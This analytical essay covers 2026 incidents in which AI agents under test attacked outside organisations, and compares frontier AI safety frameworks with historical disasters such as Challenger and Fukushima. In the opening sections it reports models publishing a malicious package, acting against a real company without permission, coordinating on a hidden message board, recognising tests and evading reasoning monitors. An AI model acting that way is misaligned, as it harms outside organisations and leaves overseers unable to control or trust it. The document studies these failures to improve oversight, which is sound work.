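The strongest evidence concerned Mythos 5. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each output that the original had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. The copies classified 79 per cent of these outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1 per cent of its actions.

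Anthropic then replayed the moment when Mythos 5 committed to publishing the malicious package. Adding evidence that the system was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that the system might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent. Yet the model went ahead about as often as before. It gave up its original route only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and it still sometimes looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

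Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company but acted on the assumption that the company had agreed to take part. In replays, more evidence that the company was real made no difference to how often the model acted against it, but a notice forbidding access cut the rate from about 69 to 23 per cent. An explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

The research model's decision to stop also looked less reassuring after Anthropic replayed that moment, because the model backed away within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of replays.

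Mythos 5's behaviour is partly blamed on a choice Anthropic made in training. Anthropic trained one version with exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, and another without them. It released the second version, which its employees found more usable and which scored only slightly worse on alignment tests. It now calls removing the exercises a mistake, made on imperfect information. In a simulated hacking test designed to provoke misconduct, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 31 per cent for Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

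Anthropic's July view was right about the immediate cause, since a sealed network would have prevented all four incidents. But AISI's test makes it hard to treat the models' behaviour as secondary, because the same model attacked outsiders when its internet access was intentional. The test had its own faults, including prompts that in some runs made the task seem impossible by legitimate means, but the agents also misbehaved in runs without such prompts.

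The two failures were also connected. Anthropic relied on the sandbox to keep Claude away from real systems and, if that failed, on Claude to recognise them and stop. Telling Claude that it had no internet access weakened the second protection when the first had failed, because the false statement gave Claude a reason to dismiss signs that the systems were real. Anthropic now asks testers to replace "You do not have internet access" with "You should not access the internet", an instruction that still applies if someone has left the connection open.

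Anthropic conducted both the July and September assessments itself. It has signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four incidents independently, initially for eight weeks with an option to extend. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR.

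## What frontier AI companies' risk frameworks leave out

When their models attacked outside organisations in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had already published frontier safety frameworks, which are rules for managing severe risks from AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to METR's work in 2023, and by 2025 twelve developers had published one. In most frameworks, the company lists a few dangerous capabilities, sets a threshold for each, tests its models against the thresholds, and names the safeguards a model needs once it crosses one. A capability missing from the list has no threshold, test or required safeguard, much as a hazard missing from a nuclear risk assessment has no event tree.

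### Thresholds and safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (speeding up AI research). Each has a "High" and a "Critical" threshold. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. Models at High need safeguards against misuse before release, and models at Critical also need safeguards during development. A committee of OpenAI staff, the Safety Advisory Group, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations, and the company's leaders decide. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra was the first model OpenAI had placed at Critical.

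| Company | First version | Latest version | Main elements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Three tracked capabilities with two thresholds each |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Version 3.4, July 2026 | A safety roadmap, and risk reports with outside review |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Version 3.1, April 2026 | "Critical capability levels" for each area of risk |

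Anthropic's framework used to look more like OpenAI's. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version matched capability levels with required protections, called AI Safety Levels, and committed the company to pause if it could not put them in place in time. Anthropic (2026) replaced this design in February with version 3.0, partly to make its decisions more transparent. In the July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI Safety Levels appear only in an appendix, and much of the document concerns risk reports. Unlike a threshold, which works only for a capability that somebody has already named, a risk report can in principle discuss any hazard.

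Google DeepMind has kept thresholds but announced new areas of risk, including harmful manipulation, in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025). The newsletter frontierrisk, in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, considers the April 2026 version an improvement overall, mainly because of its new capability levels and stricter security standard. But it calls the governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement.

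### How a hazard gets onto the list

OpenAI explains its selection more fully than most companies. It tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of these criteria.

| Criterion | What OpenAI asks | What it can screen out |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Can someone trace a causal path to severe harm? | Harm by a route nobody has worked out |
| Measurable | Can a test closely track the potential for that harm? | Harm that appears only after long use by many people |
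| Severe | Could it kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost hundreds of billions of dollars? | Frequent, smaller harms |
| Net new | Was it out of reach with the tools of 2021? | Growth in an existing harm, such as fraud |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Do people feel the harm at once, or is there no feasible remedy? | Slow harm that people could still reverse |

The "net new" criterion is looser than it sounds. An outcome counts as new if nobody could previously have achieved it at that scale or cost, or with those resources, so a large enough increase in fraud might qualify.

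The requirement that a risk be "measurable" is harder to defend, because it depends on how good the available tests are, and the lack of a test doesn't make a risk smaller. Britain's health department also had no precise estimate for a new disease, but it kept a scenario with 200 deaths.

Slow harms can fail several criteria at once. Suppose an AI product with 500 million users raises each user's annual risk of death by 1 in 100,000, perhaps through bad medical advice. It would cause about 5,000 deaths a year, but a trial with 10,000 users would see an average of one extra death every ten years, so no practical test before release would find the problem. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident as an example of severe harm. Because the deaths would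 be scattered, this product could kill thousands of people a year without causing such an incident.

Requiring all five criteria also compounds any errors. If each criterion wrongly excludes one dangerous capability in ten, and the errors are independent, the five together exclude 41 per cent. If they all exclude the same capabilities, the figure is 10 per cent. The true figure is probably in between, since slow harms also tend to be hard to measure.

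Persuasion is the clearest case of a risk that a company removed from its framework. OpenAI tracked it until April 2025, and Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reports that recent models had already reached "medium" risk. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion to other policies, including limits on political campaigning and investigations into misuse. Goldman and Kahn's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This describes the framework fairly, but OpenAI continued to work on the problem.

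Thirteen months later, OpenAI again listed harmful manipulation, as one of four categories in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. The category still has no working thresholds. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release will often work better than testing beforehand. This may well be right, but it is a reason to choose a different safeguard for manipulation, while under the five criteria it counts as a reason not to track the risk.

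OpenAI's April 2025 criteria appear to remain in force. OpenAI promised on 18 August 2026 to revise the framework, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it had begun doing so. But OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, still assesses the same three tracked capabilities.

### The case for a short list

OpenAI argues that only a limited number of AI capabilities could create new risks of severe harm, and that a high bar focuses attention on the worst risks. It handles lesser harms through other safety work. It also releases models often, so it needs tests it can repeat quickly.

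Companies have good reasons to track only a few risks. Each tracked capability requires a threat model, specialised tests, safeguards and people who understand all three. A company that tracked a hundred risks this way would probably assess most of them badly. Nuclear analysts also screen out hazards, and Katharine Hammond made a similar argument about Britain's pandemic scenarios.

Andrew Maynard, who studies the risks of new technologies at Arizona State University, uses the term "orphan risks" for risks that organisations tend to overlook because they are hard to quantify and fit nobody's existing responsibilities. An orphan risk can be well known within an organisation. For example, many people at an AI company may worry about users becoming dependent on its products, while no team has the job of deciding how much dependence is too much.

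Maynard's idea suggests an answer to the companies' argument. A company can test for only a few hazards, but it can make someone responsible for each hazard on a much longer list. That person could spend a few days a year looking for new evidence and considering whether a cheap precaution would help. TEPCO, for example, could have sealed the basement doors at Fukushima Daiichi without first working out how often great tsunamis occur.

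OpenAI has part of such a system. Its framework lists five "research categories" that do not yet meet the criteria: long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on tests), autonomous replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological risks. OpenAI promises to develop tests for them and to review the research periodically. But a capability can become a research category only if it could cause or contribute to severe harm, so the arrangement does little to address slow or scattered harms.

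### A hazard in the framework but not in the tests

OpenAI's 2025 framework included the hazard behind the July 2026 incident. OpenAI warned in it that a model with High cybersecurity skills and long-range autonomy might bypass sandboxes and monitoring, and that such a model "could compromise OpenAI's ability to track and mitigate all other risks". The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published less than two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, also listed loss of control, including a model's evasion of its developer's controls.

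However, neither document did much to protect the tests themselves. The *Preparedness Framework* required safeguards against misalignment when OpenAI made large-scale internal use of a model rated High. In February 2026, safety experts claimed that OpenAI had broken this rule with GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model rated High for cybersecurity. OpenAI replied that the rule applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, which it said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown (Fortune, 2026).

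OpenAI's reading is defensible because the condition appears in the framework's description of the risk, although not in the requirement beside it. But on this reading, a required safeguard depended on long-range autonomy, which was a research category, meaning OpenAI did not yet have mature tests for it. Fortune notes that the agents in the July incident, which worked for days without human direction, would seem to meet the condition.

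OpenAI's rules for High models left another gap because they mostly took effect at "deployment", when the company released the models or put them to use, and capability tests happen before then. The *Frontier Governance Framework* covers models released outside the company, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from models that get around oversight. In July, Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, said in The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that monitoring was lacking because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do.

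Any rule that makes safeguards depend on test results is predictably prone to underestimates of this kind. The company has to run the test to learn how dangerous a model is, so the result can't trigger any protection until the test has taken place. This matters little for most capabilities, because answering questions about viruses, for example, does not release any. It matters more in a hacking test, because the model has to attack something, and a better result means the model was more able to escape.

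The remedy is to contain a model as if it had already reached the highest level that the test can detect. OpenAI had sometimes used similar reasoning elsewhere, treating a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule that out, even without direct evidence. The same caution would have called for Critical safeguards from the start of the July tests.

OpenAI has since moved some way towards this. It now requires protection against a misaligned model during internal development as well as after release.

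### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

OpenAI's framework is fairly typical in how little it promises to search for new hazards. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. For each score, they recorded supporting quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement.

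Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. The researchers also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get if it matched the best of the twelve on each criterion.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
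| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to identify previously unknown risks. Their frameworks focused on fixed categories, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks, and did not describe how the companies would notice threats outside them. One way to look for such threats is open-ended red teaming, in which testers explore a model's capabilities without a particular harm in mind.

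The companies were also vague about how much risk they would accept. All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining this, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. A company that states no limit can't judge whether its unlisted hazards add up to too much risk. In nuclear engineering, by contrast, an analyst can compare the combined frequency of everything screened out with a target such as 0.0001 core-damage accidents a year.

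The low totals need careful interpretation. Three of the study's six researchers helped write the proposal used as its benchmark. A company can also take precautions that its framework doesn't mention. The scoring involved judgement and measured whether a commitment was present, not how well it worked. The study also predates Anthropic's redesign and Google DeepMind's latest version. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The finding on unknown risks is still hard to dismiss, since a promise to look for them would require very little of a company.

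The frameworks also resemble one another because companies borrow from each other. OpenAI acknowledges that its five criteria were partly inspired by Meta's framework and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Borrowing spreads good ideas quickly, but it also spreads omissions. The UK's four governments similarly shared the omissions of the single pandemic risk assessment they all relied on.

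Several companies also measure risk relative to their competitors, which Stelling and colleagues think could weaken standards across the industry. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promises first to confirm that the situation has changed, announce the adjustment and check that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Even so, if one company lowers its standards, others could have a reason to lower theirs, so their safeguards would not fail independently.

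### Safeguards that fail together

Companies rely on defence in depth once a model has become dangerous. OpenAI describes three reinforcing safeguards: training that makes a model less likely to misbehave, monitoring that detects misbehaviour, and security measures that limit what the model can reach. If each safeguard failed to stop an attack 1 time in 10, and the failures were independent, all three would fail together 1 time in 1,000. If instead 30% of each safeguard's failures had a cause that disabled all three, the joint failure rate under the beta-factor model would be about 3 in 100, or thirty times higher. Adding a fourth safeguard with the same weakness would barely reduce that rate.

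In a 2025 paper, Leonard Dung and Florian Mai examined how far the failures of different alignment techniques, the methods developers use to keep AI systems from causing harm, overlap. They compared seven techniques with seven failure modes, meaning conditions under which a technique might fail. They point out that combining the techniques would add no protection if all of them failed under the same conditions. The comparison is based on how the techniques work, so it can identify shared weaknesses but not the probability that two techniques will fail together.

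A model that behaves well only while it thinks someone is watching would be one such shared weakness. Training based on people's judgements would reward its good behaviour, and the model would then pass the tests meant to check that training, so both safeguards would fail for the same reason.

After the July incident, OpenAI built simulated hacking tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding infrastructure. Without its normal safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 56 per cent of the tests and Astra never did. This is a large improvement if Astra behaves the same way outside tests. But the system card for the later GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that it showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of knowing when it was being tested, and was better at evading some monitoring of its reasoning. An ability to recognise oversight could make alignment test results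 look better and monitors less effective.

Using language models as monitors introduces another shared weakness. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 paper by Elliot Kim and colleagues, compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. On a question with four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. The larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even across different companies and architectures.

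To assess safety, a company needs to know how often a second monitor misses an attack that the first has missed. How often models agree on a wrong answer to an exam question is only indirect evidence of this. The effect could be large. Two independent monitors that each miss 5 per cent of attacks would together miss 0.25 per cent. If the second misses half of what gets past the first, the two together miss 2.5 per cent, ten times as many. The results from Kim and colleagues suggest that buying the second monitor from another company would help less than one might hope.

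A monitor can also fail by accepting an agent's mistaken reasoning. Mythos 5's reasoning wrongly treated real systems as simulated, and Anthropic's monitor accepted this when it read the reasoning. The same error led to the failure of both the model's own restraint and the monitor meant to check it.

Safeguards give better protection when they work in different ways. In OpenAI's September breach, the monitors kept working after the network restrictions failed, because a gap in a network does not affect a program that reads an agent's actions. OpenAI traced the July attack after an alert from a conventional security tool, which did not depend on a language model's judgement. OpenAI expects models soon to do most security work, including defence against other models. This may be necessary, since people cannot keep up with thousands of agents, but it would make the three safeguards more alike.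 There is a good case for keeping a few simple controls that a model's arguments cannot affect, such as a physically disconnected cable or an alarm that sounds on any traffic to a public address.

### Finding hazards before listing them

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding hazards without starting from a list of dangerous capabilities. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it for complex systems in which accidents can happen even though no component has broken. The analyst defines the losses to avoid, then maps who or what controls each part of the system and what information returns to the controller. For every control action, the analyst asks whether harm could follow from omitting it, taking it at the wrong moment, taking it when it is not needed, or stopping it too soon or too late. Finally, the analyst works out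 why that might happen.

In the July tests, for example, the loss to avoid is damage to an outside organisation, and one control action is stopping a test. Staff might fail to stop a dangerous test because they did not know it was dangerous. The analyst then asks what information reaches them from a running test, and finds that no monitor is reading the agents' reasoning or actions. Mapping the connections would also show that every sandbox can reach the same package service, which can reach the internet. The analyst can find both problems without explaining why an agent would attack anyone.

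This example benefits from hindsight, and an analyst who left the package service off the map would have missed the problem. Simon Mylius gave STPA a fairer test in 2025 by applying it to a published outline of a safety case for controlling an AI agent. He found that the method could identify causes of harm that a less structured analysis might miss. But STPA does not estimate probabilities, so an expert has to judge which of the many scenarios matter.

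Probabilistic risk assessment estimates how likely and how severe harms are, and Anna Wisakanto and colleagues proposed a version for AI in 2025. Assessors work through a broad classification of an AI system's features, such as its abilities, knowledge and the tools it can use. They trace paths from each feature to possible harm in society, assign bands of likelihood and severity, and record their assumptions. The record would be valuable even if the estimates were poor, because a reviewer could see what the assessors had screened out and why.

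The numbers would probably be poor for now. Nuclear engineers have decades of records on pumps and valves, but a new AI model has none, and its failure rate may change when someone gives it a new tool or more time to work. Touzet and colleagues also found that AI risk models tend to overlook dependencies, and a precise-looking total that did so could repeat the rating agencies' mistake.

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. They must also follow a structured process to identify other risks, starting from broad categories such as public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and consider evidence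 from similar models.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is the company's public summary under the Code. It describes a process for identifying risks, then lists only the four required categories. The full document that OpenAI gives the regulator may contain more, or OpenAI may have searched carefully and found that nothing else qualifies. But outsiders cannot tell how thorough the search was. Companies could show this by publishing the risks they considered and rejected, with their reasons.

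The Code has still had an effect, since OpenAI put harmful manipulation back on its published list in a document written to meet legal requirements. California's law on frontier AI, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a framework and, as Stelling and colleagues explain, allows fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own. The threat of a fine gives a company little reason to add a hazard to its list, and perhaps a small reason to leave one out.

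## Why organisations keep a hazard out of view

In most of these cases, somebody knew about the hazard before it did any harm. TEPCO's engineers had calculated a 15.7-metre tsunami, federal investigators had described how Texas power plants froze in 2011, and a team at OpenAI had seen signs of the agents' message board in May. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that this is the usual pattern, and that people mistake disasters for freak accidents when the risks were well known but nobody acted on them, for social, political and economic reasons. That overstates how widely the risk was known in the mortgage crisis, where a few specialists found a dangerous correlation and never wrote it up. Since the 1970s, sociologists have tried to explain how people can know of a hazard while their organisation carries on as if it did not exist.

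### Missed warnings and normal accidents

The British sociologist Barry Turner read dozens of official accident reports for *Man-Made Disasters* (1978). He concluded that disasters usually have an "incubation period", often years long, in which warning signs build up but conflict with what people believe about the hazard. One of his main examples was the Welsh village of Aberfan, where a heap of colliery waste slid onto a school in 1966 and killed 144 people, most of them children. Three years earlier, a local council engineer had written to the National Coal Board about the danger to the school.

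Turner called such events failures of foresight. If he is right, investigators should find old warnings, often from outsiders, and an organisation busy with a different, better-defined problem, which he called a decoy. British pandemic planning fits this pattern very well, because planners focused almost entirely on influenza.

Perrow's explanation in *Normal Accidents* (1984) starts from the technology. Some systems are complex, meaning their parts can interact in ways nobody expects, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. His leading example was the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, recount how a relief valve stuck open while the operators faced contradictory readings. Their training had covered expected faults, but not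 this combination.

Perrow concluded that systems of this kind will occasionally have accidents however well people run them, and that extra safety devices can make things worse. In 1966, a metal plate added to the Fermi reactor near Detroit as a safety measure broke loose and blocked the coolant, and some of the fuel melted.

Few of the cases here are normal accidents in Perrow's sense. A wave flooding a basement and a pipe freezing are both simple events. The July incident at OpenAI comes closest, because impossible tasks, persistent agents and a shared package service combined in a way nobody had planned for.

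### The Challenger launch decision

The contractor Morton Thiokol made the space shuttle's two booster rockets in segments in Utah, and workers joined them in Florida. Each of the six joints between segments had two rubber O-rings, one behind the other, to keep hot gas from escaping. At ignition the pressure bent the joint slightly open, and the rings had to spring into the gap within a fraction of a second. Cold rubber springs back more slowly. The second ring was a backup for the first, but cold stiffened both, so the loss of sealing was a common-cause failure.

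In December 1982, NASA officially stopped relying on the second ring because tests showed that it might not seal once the joint had bent. The agency then issued a waiver and kept flying.

Hot gas was not supposed to reach the rings, but it damaged one on the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, and others later. Engineers ran tests, found that a ring could lose much more rubber and still seal, and accepted the damage. When gas had burned a third of the way through one ring, officials described this as a safety factor of three. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the presidential commission that investigated the accident, objected that the design allowed for no erosion, so any erosion meant that something was wrong.

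On 27 January 1986, the night before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers learned that it would be far colder than on any earlier flight. In a teleconference with NASA, they recommended waiting until the boosters' O-rings were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer, the temperature on the coldest flight so far. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project for NASA, asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's staff asked for a break to talk privately, during which a senior manager told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

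In the argument that night, the engineers pointed out that the coldest flight had let the most soot past a first ring. NASA's managers replied that soot had also got past a ring on one of the warmest flights, at 75°F. The discussion dealt mainly with flights that had suffered damage, but the link between temperature and damage is clear only when the undamaged flights are included.

| Temperature of the O-rings | Flights | Flights with damage at these joints |
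|---|---|---|
| 53–63°F (12–17°C) | 4 | 4 |
| 66–81°F (19–27°C) | 19 | 3 |

If temperature had made no difference, there would have been about a 1 in 250 chance that the four coldest flights were all among the seven damaged ones.

In 1989 the statisticians Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley worked out what these 23 flights implied for Challenger. They fitted the curve

ln(p / (1 − p)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × T,

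where p is the chance of damage to the first ring in any one joint and T is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit. At 31°F, their figure for the launch, p is 82 per cent, so about five of the six joints should have had a damaged first ring. At 60°F it is 14 per cent, or slightly less than one joint in six.

Damage to one ring was not enough to destroy the shuttle, so Dalal and his colleagues also estimated the chance that gas would get past a damaged first ring, that it would then damage the second, and that the second would fail. Each estimate assumed that the earlier steps had already happened, which avoided the mistake of treating the two rings as independent. They put the chance of a catastrophic failure at at least 13 per cent at 31°F and about 2 per cent at 60°F. The first figure is uncertain because it comes from extending the curve 22 degrees below the temperature of the coldest earlier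 flight, but waiting for a warmer day was clearly the better choice.

Feynman found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. On the managers' figure, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for almost 300 years and expected to lose only one. Both groups knew that the first 24 flights had all come back. This record did little to show which group was right, because even on the engineers' figure there was a 79 per cent chance of 24 safe flights in a row. NASA had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68, by the time it retired the fleet in 2011.

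### How a warning sign becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that managers had mostly followed safety rules when they decided to launch the shuttle. She had begun her research believing that they had knowingly broken the rules to keep to the schedule. Each time an O-ring came back damaged from an earlier flight, engineers reported the damage, tested it, explained it and formally accepted it as a tolerable risk. The accepted damage then became the standard for judging the next flight. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance.

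She also described structural secrecy, in which the division of work and the chain of reporting keep information from people who need it, without anyone deciding to hide it. The senior officials responsible for launching Challenger never learned that Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch.

If Vaughan is right, safety limits will loosen gradually while the paperwork stays in order, so an audit that checks for broken rules will find little. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies in oil and gas, nuclear power, aviation, healthcare and rail that found signs of the same process in all five industries.

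Perrow complained that Vaughan had used culture as an explanation in place of power. The private discussion at Thiokol partly supports him. The engineers did not regard the risk as normal that night, and four managers overruled them after an important customer had objected. Vaughan explains much better how reviewers had come to accept the ring damage over the previous five years.

Normalisation also depends on repeated warning signs that do no harm. Power plants in Texas froze in 1989 and again in 2011, and Silicon Valley Bank repeatedly breached its own limits. But TEPCO had no series of small tsunamis to get used to, and Britain had no small coronavirus pandemics, so Turner's theory explains those two cases better. Vaughan's picture of people sincerely following the rules also does not fit the data manipulation at Hamaoka.

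### Can good organisation prevent such accidents?

From the 1980s, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear power company, all of which ran dangerous technology with very few accidents. People in these high-reliability organisations took small errors seriously, practised for emergencies and, in a crisis, let whoever knew most decide, whatever their rank. According to one well-known story from the carrier Carl Vinson, a seaman reported that he had lost a tool on the flight deck. Officers diverted airborne aircraft to bases on land until someone found it, and the seaman received a commendation.

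These researchers expect an organisation with such habits to avoid most serious accidents, while Perrow expects accidents in complex, tightly coupled systems despite them. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both views on the American nuclear arsenal. He thought this would be an easy case for high-reliability theory, because the arsenal had never caused an accidental war or nuclear explosion. But he found a long series of near misses, some involving the safeguards themselves. In January 1968 a bomber carrying nuclear weapons crashed in Greenland, a few miles from an early-warning radar. Its crew was there to check, if the radar went silent, whether the Soviet Union had destroyed it. If the bomber had hit the radar, commanders might have mistaken the accident for an attack.

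Sagan concluded that Perrow's theory explained this record better. That seems right for nuclear weapons, but the disagreement is partly about how often an organisation gets to practise. An aircraft carrier's crew handles thousands of landings and finds out within seconds whether each one went well. TEPCO ran Fukushima Daiichi for forty years without a large tsunami. AI companies run a great many tests, and their agents leave written records, so they get far more small warnings than TEPCO did. Anthropic could find its incidents only because it had kept the transcripts. High-reliability methods are therefore more useful to AI companies than to an operator like TEPCO, provided that someone reads the records.

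### Factors that recur across the cases

NASA was clearly under production pressure, as it wanted to fly 24 shuttle missions a year and managed nine in 1985. Production pressure also shaped Boeing's 737 MAX, one of which crashed in 2018 and another in 2019. According to Barkett and colleagues, Boeing modified an old design because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and spared airlines costly simulator training. The new model's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software that could push its nose down. During development, Boeing gave this software more control over the aircraft and let it depend on a single sensor. Kroll and colleagues note that Boeing told regulators the system had already worked on a military tanker, but that the airliner's version differed in important ways.

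Admitting a hazard can be expensive even without time pressure. TEPCO feared that precautions against tsunamis would lead to demands to shut the Fukushima Daiichi plant. A manager who spends five years at a site that floods on average once in 500 years has a 99 per cent chance of leaving before a flood, but building a seawall would add to this year's costs.

Owners may also bear only part of the harm. Suppose a disaster would cost $100 billion and happens on average once in 1,000 years, so the expected loss is $100 million a year. If the company is worth $20 billion, its owners can lose no more than that, and their expected loss is only $20 million a year. Spending $50 million a year to prevent the disaster would save money overall but lose money for the owners. The economist Steven Shavell called this the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

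Legal liability can also make it risky for an organisation to investigate a hazard. In the cases against TEPCO's executives, the company's own 2008 calculation was central evidence that they could have foreseen the tsunami, and an executive who had never ordered the calculation would have been easier to defend.

In other cases, the information existed but the wrong team held it. The specialists who noticed the correlation between mortgage securities were not responsible for rating mortgage CDOs. The participants in Exercise Alice wanted to know how South Korea had contained MERS, but no official had the job of finding out.

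People often explain such failures by groupthink, a term the psychologist Irving Janis made popular in 1972 for close-knit groups whose members suppress doubts to preserve agreement. Experiments have given the theory only mixed support. It also fits these cases less well than it seems to, because Thiokol's engineers, the whistleblowers at Hamaoka and Britain's chief scientific adviser all voiced their doubts, and the people in charge could disregard them.

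A reviewer who depends on the organisation under review is less likely to revive doubts that the organisation has dropped. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries tend to gain control of the agencies that regulate them, which economists call regulatory capture. This can happen without bribes or promises of jobs if a regulator relies on the industry for information and expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing employees do much of the safety analysis for the 737 MAX, and FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who objected. Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and the credit rating agencies depended on fees from the banks.

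Afterwards, the people responsible may call the event an act of God, which can save them a great deal of money. Japan's law on nuclear compensation exempts the operator if an exceptionally grave natural disaster caused the damage, although the government decided that the exemption did not cover TEPCO. Goldman Sachs gave a similar explanation in August 2007, after some of its funds had lost heavily. Its chief financial officer, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If prices followed a bell curve, even one such move would be unlikely in the lifetime of the universe, so it is much more likely that the bank's model was wrong.

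In the table, "strong" means that documents, findings or admissions show the factor directly, and "some" means that the evidence is indirect or disputed.

| Case | Production pressure | Cost of admitting the hazard | Information with the wrong people | Dependent reviewer | Called unforeseeable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | Strong | Some | Strong | Strong | Little |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Little | Strong | Some | Strong | Strong |
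| Mortgage securities | Strong | Some | Strong | Strong | Some |
| Texas power failure | Little | Strong | Strong | Some | Little |
| British pandemic planning | Little | Little | Strong | Strong | Strong |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Some | Little | Strong | Some | Some |
| Anthropic and Irregular | Some | Little | Strong | Some | Little |

Misplaced information is the most consistent factor. Fukushima is the partial exception, because TEPCO and the regulator both knew that a high enough wave would cut the plant's power. The British case is the most instructive about motives, because its planners had nothing to sell and little to lose by listing another disease, yet they still missed a coronavirus pandemic. Commercial pressure makes these failures more likely, but removing it would not be enough to prevent them.

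### AI laboratories and the 2026 resignations

Barkett and colleagues argue that AI companies are already normalising deviance. They find that these companies combine production pressure, false assurance from past success, structural secrecy and weak independent oversight. They suggest that each model a company releases without a catastrophe makes it harder to argue for stricter standards for the next. The companies also write, run and enforce their own tests, much as Boeing's staff certified their own aircraft.

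The July incident supports only part of this. On 27 June, staff saw agents misusing OpenAI's package service and let the run continue. But the people who handled the July outage apparently did not know about the message board, so they could hardly have come to accept it as normal, and structural secrecy better describes what happened.

Barkett and colleagues also rely on the public departures of safety researchers, and two more followed that autumn. Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, announced on 8 September that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing to build AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives". Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns* that Coxon thought OpenAI's staff had not fully taken in what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff had, but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival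 to be as careful.

Coxon's account is better evidence of the companies' incentives than of any particular failure. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he said that in his four months at Anthropic he had not seen it compromise safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected that it would, because people under pressure to race have to cut corners. He gave up Anthropic shares to say this, leaving two months before they would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI.

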